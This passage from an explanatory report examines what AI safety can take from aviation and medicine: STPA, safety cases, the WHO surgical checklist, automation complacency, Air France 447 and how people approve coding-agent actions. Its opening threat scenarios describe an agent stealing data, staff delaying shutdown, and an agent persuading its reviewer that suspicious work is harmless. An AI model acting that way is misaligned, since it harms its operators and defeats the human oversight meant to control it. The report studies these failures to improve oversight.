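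Several of the scenarios involved people more than software. In one, staff detect that the agent is trying to steal data but delay shutting it down because an important project is unfinished and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades the person who checks its work that something suspicious is harmless. A third involves an ordinary software bug that nobody notices because nothing checks whether a command worked. Ren and colleagues' interviews with testers in China suggest the first scenario is realistic, since one team there had to stop testing after finding a serious weakness.

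Mylius did the exercise on paper rather than studying a working system at a company. The original sketch was not meant to be complete, so finding gaps in it is weaker evidence than finding gaps in a company's finished analysis. He accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same things. He recommends that a company try STPA on one threat model and record the costs and findings. One or two people would do the work, collecting details from colleagues who know the system well.

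Mylius cites one encouraging precedent, in which two Google engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects that would probably have led to the prevention of at least four major incidents if they had been found earlier. That judgement was made with hindsight, but the analysis took little staff time.

He also hopes language models can do more of the analysis, because STPA breaks it into small, well-defined tasks. A model could certainly fill in tables like the one about urgent messages, but it would be less likely to have information about what a particular company's security team would dare to do the day before a launch.

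### Arguing that a system is safe

STPA is a method for finding ways a system could cause harm, while a safety case is an argument that the system is safe enough for a given use. Safety cases came to AI more from British industry than from aviation. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, a public inquiry recommended that each offshore operator set out in writing why its installation was safe. The nuclear industry, the railways and the armed forces also use safety cases.

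In 2024, several groups proposed safety cases for advanced AI, including researchers at the British government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. They published templates and sketches, some in a notation from safety engineering that links each claim to the argument and evidence supporting it. Anthropic also published sketches that year. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework required an adequate safety case before the release of any model that reached a dangerous level of capability.

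Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who has to show that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is, and may not notice what is missing. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people, supports her argument. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the work largely as paperwork and missed serious dangers.

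Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod had a bad one, and that a good one exposes its reasoning so that others can attack it. The safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask authors to search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. Independent reviewers can then look for more. This is a good answer when the reviewers are independent and know the system, but it is less convincing if an AI developer writes the case, chooses the reviewers and decides what they may see.

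Mylius suggests combining STPA with safety cases. The team writing the safety case would first use STPA to list the losses, hazards, unsafe actions and their causes, and the safety case would then have to address each item. This would make it harder to leave out an awkward danger, although a team that wants to launch can still draw a control structure that makes its system look safer than it is. In Mylius's own exercise, the question of who had the authority to shut the agent down came from the hazard analysis.

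### The surgical checklist

Hospitals have tested a practice borrowed from aviation on far more people than AI companies have. In the 2000s the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted a short checklist that surgeons anywhere could use. Weiser, Haynes and colleagues (2010), in *Perspectives in quality*, describe how the team developing it studied seven decades of aviation practice. Daniel Boorman of the aircraft maker Boeing worked with the team and co-wrote the paper.

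Aviation's checklist designers had learned to keep a list to a page and to include only "killer items", steps that people often forget and that are very dangerous to skip. They place each list at a natural pause, when a crew can still correct an omission. The WHO team chose pauses before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. At each pause the staff confirm aloud that they have completed steps such as giving antibiotics, and say what they are worried about. The team tried each draft with a single group of staff, fixed what confused them, then tried it elsewhere. They aimed for a list that would take 60 to 90 seconds.

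*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated after, in eight hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate from 11 to 7 per cent.

Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and the Canadian province of Ontario encouraged all its hospitals to use it. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in the three months before and the three months after each one began using a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could have been due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

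The Ontario study was large enough to rule out an effect like the first one in the period it covered. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher, which excludes a halving but not a modest benefit.

*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) covers both sides of the argument about what went wrong. Urbach and Dimick doubt the original result because surgical deaths were already falling in many places, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes. They add that striking results tend to come from hospitals or teams that completed the whole programme, which probably differ from the others in many ways. In South Carolina, deaths fell in the hospitals that completed a training programme, but introducing checklists had no overall effect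 on the state's death rate.

Haynes and Gawande, who helped create the checklist, blame the way Ontario introduced it. They say that three months was too short and that the figures included many minor operations that hardly anyone dies from. They point to Scotland, where the checklist was part of a carefully supported national programme and surgical deaths fell by 39 per cent. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* gives the fall as 36.6 per cent and notes that deaths among patients who had no surgery did not improve in the same way. That difference makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals a less likely explanation, but it cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the surgical programme, which Haynes and Gawande accept nobody can fully do.

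Interviews with staff help explain how a hospital could adopt the checklist without its staff carrying it out properly. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada in 2011, 17 of them in Ontario. Many hospitals had announced the checklist by memo and given little or no training. Surgeons were sometimes out of the room at the important moments, or were there but not listening. Nurses often had to lead the review, and some did not feel able to direct a surgeon.

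Hospitals had also changed the list to suit their existing routines. Some moved parts of it outside the operating room, so the team never gathered to talk. The records did not show this because staff marked the checklist as complete when they had done only part of it. One surgeon explained that otherwise the manager would ask why the operation had gone ahead.

More than 900 people were invited, so the 51 who took part may have had stronger views than most. Their accounts still fit Weiser and colleagues' description of how the two professions differ. Pilots expect a briefing before a flight, and one of the two pilots has the job of watching for the other's mistakes. Operating rooms usually have one person in charge and no such habits, so the checklist had to get people talking as well as guide what they said, and it could not give a nurse the standing to stop a surgeon.

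Gagliardi and colleagues cite a hospital study in which each team member led the part of the checklist closest to their own work. The share of items completed rose from 54 to 97 per cent, and the improvement lasted at least 18 months. The study measured whether teams used the checklist, so it doesn't show how many deaths this prevented.

### People from aviation, or only their documents

The WHO team had a colleague from Boeing. There is much less evidence of similar contact at AI companies. Mylius worked from the STPA handbook and a published sketch, though he thanks John Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, for reviewing his paper. Thomas also co-wrote Google's account of its STPA trial, but that trial concerned the reliability of online services. The AI staff whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed were introduced to STPA through a short explanation.

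None of these works describes a leading AI developer working with pilots, air traffic controllers or accident investigators on the safety of its models, and neither do GovAI's or Fischer and Presta's accounts of the 2026 incidents. Aviation's methods therefore seem to have reached AI mainly through documents and a few safety engineers, though some companies may have consulted aviation practitioners without disclosing it.

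A developer could test what retired ASRS analysts would add without waiting for a new law. It could ask two of them to spend six months reading its engineers' reports of odd model behaviour, calling the engineers back and recording what the calls added to the written reports. The company would first have to promise the engineers some protection, or the analysts might receive few reports, as the FAA did in 1975.

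## What pilots learned about supervising automation

Airline pilots spend most of a long flight watching an autopilot that almost never goes wrong. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people do this, and their findings matter for any AI system whose safety depends on a person checking its work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who automate a job because they think people are unreliable still leave the tasks they cannot automate to people. The operator mostly watches, then has to take over when the machine cannot cope.

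Watching an automated system is poor preparation for taking over from it. Manual skills fade without use, especially the sense of when to move a control and how far. Collins would call this sense somatic, and reading a manual does not maintain it. Someone who controls a plant by hand also has a mental picture of what it is doing and is about to do. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived up to half an hour before a shift to form this picture, but someone responding to an alarm starts without it. Emergencies also tend to need unusual actions, so they demand more skill than normal operation.

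People are also bad at monitoring a display on which little happens. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to one for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the person who has to judge those decisions has "an impossible task".

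Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator. She also reported a concern that operators at the time were relying on skills they had built over years of manual work, and that their successors would not have those skills.

### Experiments on complacency

In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system dealt with engine faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteers then had to correct themselves. They caught 33 per cent of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82 per cent when it kept switching between high and low. Volunteers who only watched the engine gauges did much better than those who also had other tasks.

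Automation complacency therefore depends partly on where busy people direct their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed such experiments and concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice or miss a problem because the system did not point it out. In one study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave professional pilots in a simulator a false message that an engine was on fire. All the pilots who received the message shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered seeing further signs of fire that had not been there.

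Faults occurred far more often in these experiments than they do in an airliner. If people miss faults that occur several times an hour, they will probably find it even harder to stay alert for one that occurs once in a career.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by BEA, the French air accident investigators, reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

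The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were in charge. At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

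The copilot at the controls took over at once, but he raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said, "we've lost the speeds". He then read out messages from a screen, but none identified the faulty speed measurements as the cause. He noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The copilot at the controls lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

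Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, a stall warning began to sound continuously. The copilot who was flying applied full power and raised the nose again. Neither copilot ever mentioned the warning. It sounded for 54 seconds and stopped around the time the captain returned. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

The stall warning stopped because the measured speeds had become too low for the system to treat as valid. When the copilot finally lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning resumed. A pilot who trusted the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

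### Why training and warnings helped only in part

All three pilots had trained in a simulator for a loss of airspeed readings during the previous year or so. But in the simulator the instruments disagreed without the many alarms and messages of the real failure. The copilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and when they expected the warning. They had no experience of flying by hand at high altitude, because the autopilot normally flew the plane there.

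The crew also had reasons to doubt the stall warning. It had sounded twice, briefly, just after the disconnection, and BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss such warnings as false. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. Guidance bars on the display had reappeared and at times pointed upwards. The flying copilot may have thought that the aircraft was going too fast, or that an Airbus could not stall, which is nearly true while its protections are working.

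These explanations are inferences, since nobody can ask the crew. The accident is also a poor example of complacency in the narrow sense, because the copilots noticed the disconnection immediately. They lacked recent practice and a clear picture of what the aircraft was doing, which Bainbridge had also written about.

BEA made 41 recommendations to aviation authorities, including several on pilot training, simulators and cockpit displays. American regulators have since required airline pilots to practise full stalls in simulators. This training should help with the failure investigators now understand, but as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

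### A Navy pilot at the road safety agency

Mary "Missy" Cummings brought this knowledge to automated driving. She was one of the first female fighter pilots in the US Navy and later ran the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory at Duke University. In October 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) appointed her as a senior safety adviser. The Drive reported that the post was temporary.

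Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot can steer and control speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. Drivers are in much the same position as pilots, but they have no simulator training and often much less time to react, since a car on a motorway travels about 30 metres a second. Cummings had called for regulation of these previously unregulated systems, according to KTVZ's *Tesla fan attacks on government’s new safety advisor are ‘calculated’*. The New York Times' *Carmakers Are Pushing Autonomous Tech. This Engineer Wants Limits* reported that, after more than a year at the agency, she said drivers trusted the systems too much and regulators needed to restrict their use.

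Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, objected to Missy Cummings's appointment as a safety adviser at NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Bloomberg's *Tesla Fans, Musk in Uproar as NHTSA Taps ‘Biased’ Safety Adviser* (2021) quotes him calling her record "extremely biased against Tesla". It also reports that she sat on the board of Veoneer, which promoted lidar, a laser-based sensor that Musk had scorned and rival carmakers had adopted. The board seat raised a reasonable concern about a conflict of interest, and the agency later ordered her to stay out of Tesla matters, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA Safety Advisor Dr. Mary “Missy” Cummings ordered to recuse herself*. But Musk's objection did not address her argument about drivers. The head of another federal safety agency called the attacks on her a calculated attempt to distract from safety questions.

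It is hard to credit Cummings with particular changes. NHTSA had begun investigating Autopilot before she arrived. In December 2023, after she had left, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger checks on whether drivers were paying attention. The following April, Senator Markey's office was still urging the agency in a letter to "take firm control of the wheel". In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* was still setting out options for Congress.

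Cummings also applied her experience to AI more widely. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, she compared driverless cars with language models and argued that neither can exercise judgement under uncertainty.

### People who approve an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes and runs code on a user's computer. It originally asked for permission before most actions so that the user could stop dangerous ones. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. This rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will approve 99.9 per cent.

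Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would explain some of the decline. Anthropic was also about to replace most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people did badly. But only a very large bias could make a reliable safeguard appear to fail six times out of seven.

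Users treat plans differently from permission requests, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for approval. Plans arrive less often and concern what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone. Many of these rejections probably reflect preference, so the figure shows that people read plans but not that they would notice a dangerous one.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

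The Decoder was more sceptical about the same data, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Users supplied missing technical information or a correction in 32 per cent of interruptions, but in 17 per cent they stopped the agent because it was slow, had hung or was doing too much, so the reasons for interrupting do not settle the matter. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The data do not show how many serious mistakes they missed.

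### Doctors given wrong advice

Approving a doctor's prescription or an agent's command is a yes-or-no decision, but people also rely on AI when they form their own judgements. Qazi, Ali and colleagues studied this in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups, and both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically.

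The physicians given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. Some of that gap reflects the help the first group got from correct advice, but the trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much.

A larger American experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), did measure how clinicians performed alone. The 457 participants diagnosed 73 per cent of cases correctly without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, which was not a language model, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this drop.

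Both studies used written cases, so no patient could contradict the advice. But the Pakistani physicians encountered an error in half their cases, which should have made them suspicious. In the 1993 flight simulation, people were least watchful when the system behaved consistently, so a medical model that is nearly always right may be harder to check than one that often fails.

### Whether an agent is like an autopilot

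Someone supervising an AI agent can usually let it wait an hour while they think, which a pilot cannot do with an aircraft in the air. Bainbridge made the same distinction, writing that where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the straightforward solution is to shut it down automatically.

Most of an agent's actions can also be undone. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and 0.8 per cent of them appeared irreversible, for example sending an email to a customer. Programmers can test code before releasing it and return to an earlier version if it fails.

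However, extra time only helps people if they use it, and most of the testers who approved the dangerous command could have read it again. Because only 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, a reviewer sees one about every 125 actions, and few of those will be mistakes. People monitor worst when they are looking for a rare problem among routine requests. Undoing an action also depends on noticing that it was wrong before other work has been built on it.

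Anthropic acknowledges that software is an unusually favourable case. In medicine, law or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. The skills needed for review may also fade. Many people who now review an agent's code learned by writing their own, much as Bainbridge's operators had learned on manual plants. People who start with agents may get less of that practice.

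Part of this lesson has therefore reached the design of agents. Anthropic advises against requiring people to approve every action, and wants products that help them see what an agent is doing and step in. It based this view on its own data, more than forty years after Bainbridge's paper. Its automated check now handles most requests and blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use. This division of work spares people hundreds of trivial decisions but leaves them the hardest ones, which they may face after hours without having to make a decision.

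Airport security keeps such reviewers in practice by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a real bag. The screener learns straight away that it was a test. Bainbridge warned that deliberately making a computer fail more often would make operators distrust it, but telling them immediately should prevent most of that distrust. A company could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in its programmers' ordinary work and count how many they caught in the first week and after three months. Unlike Anthropic's testers, these programmers would be protecting their own projects.
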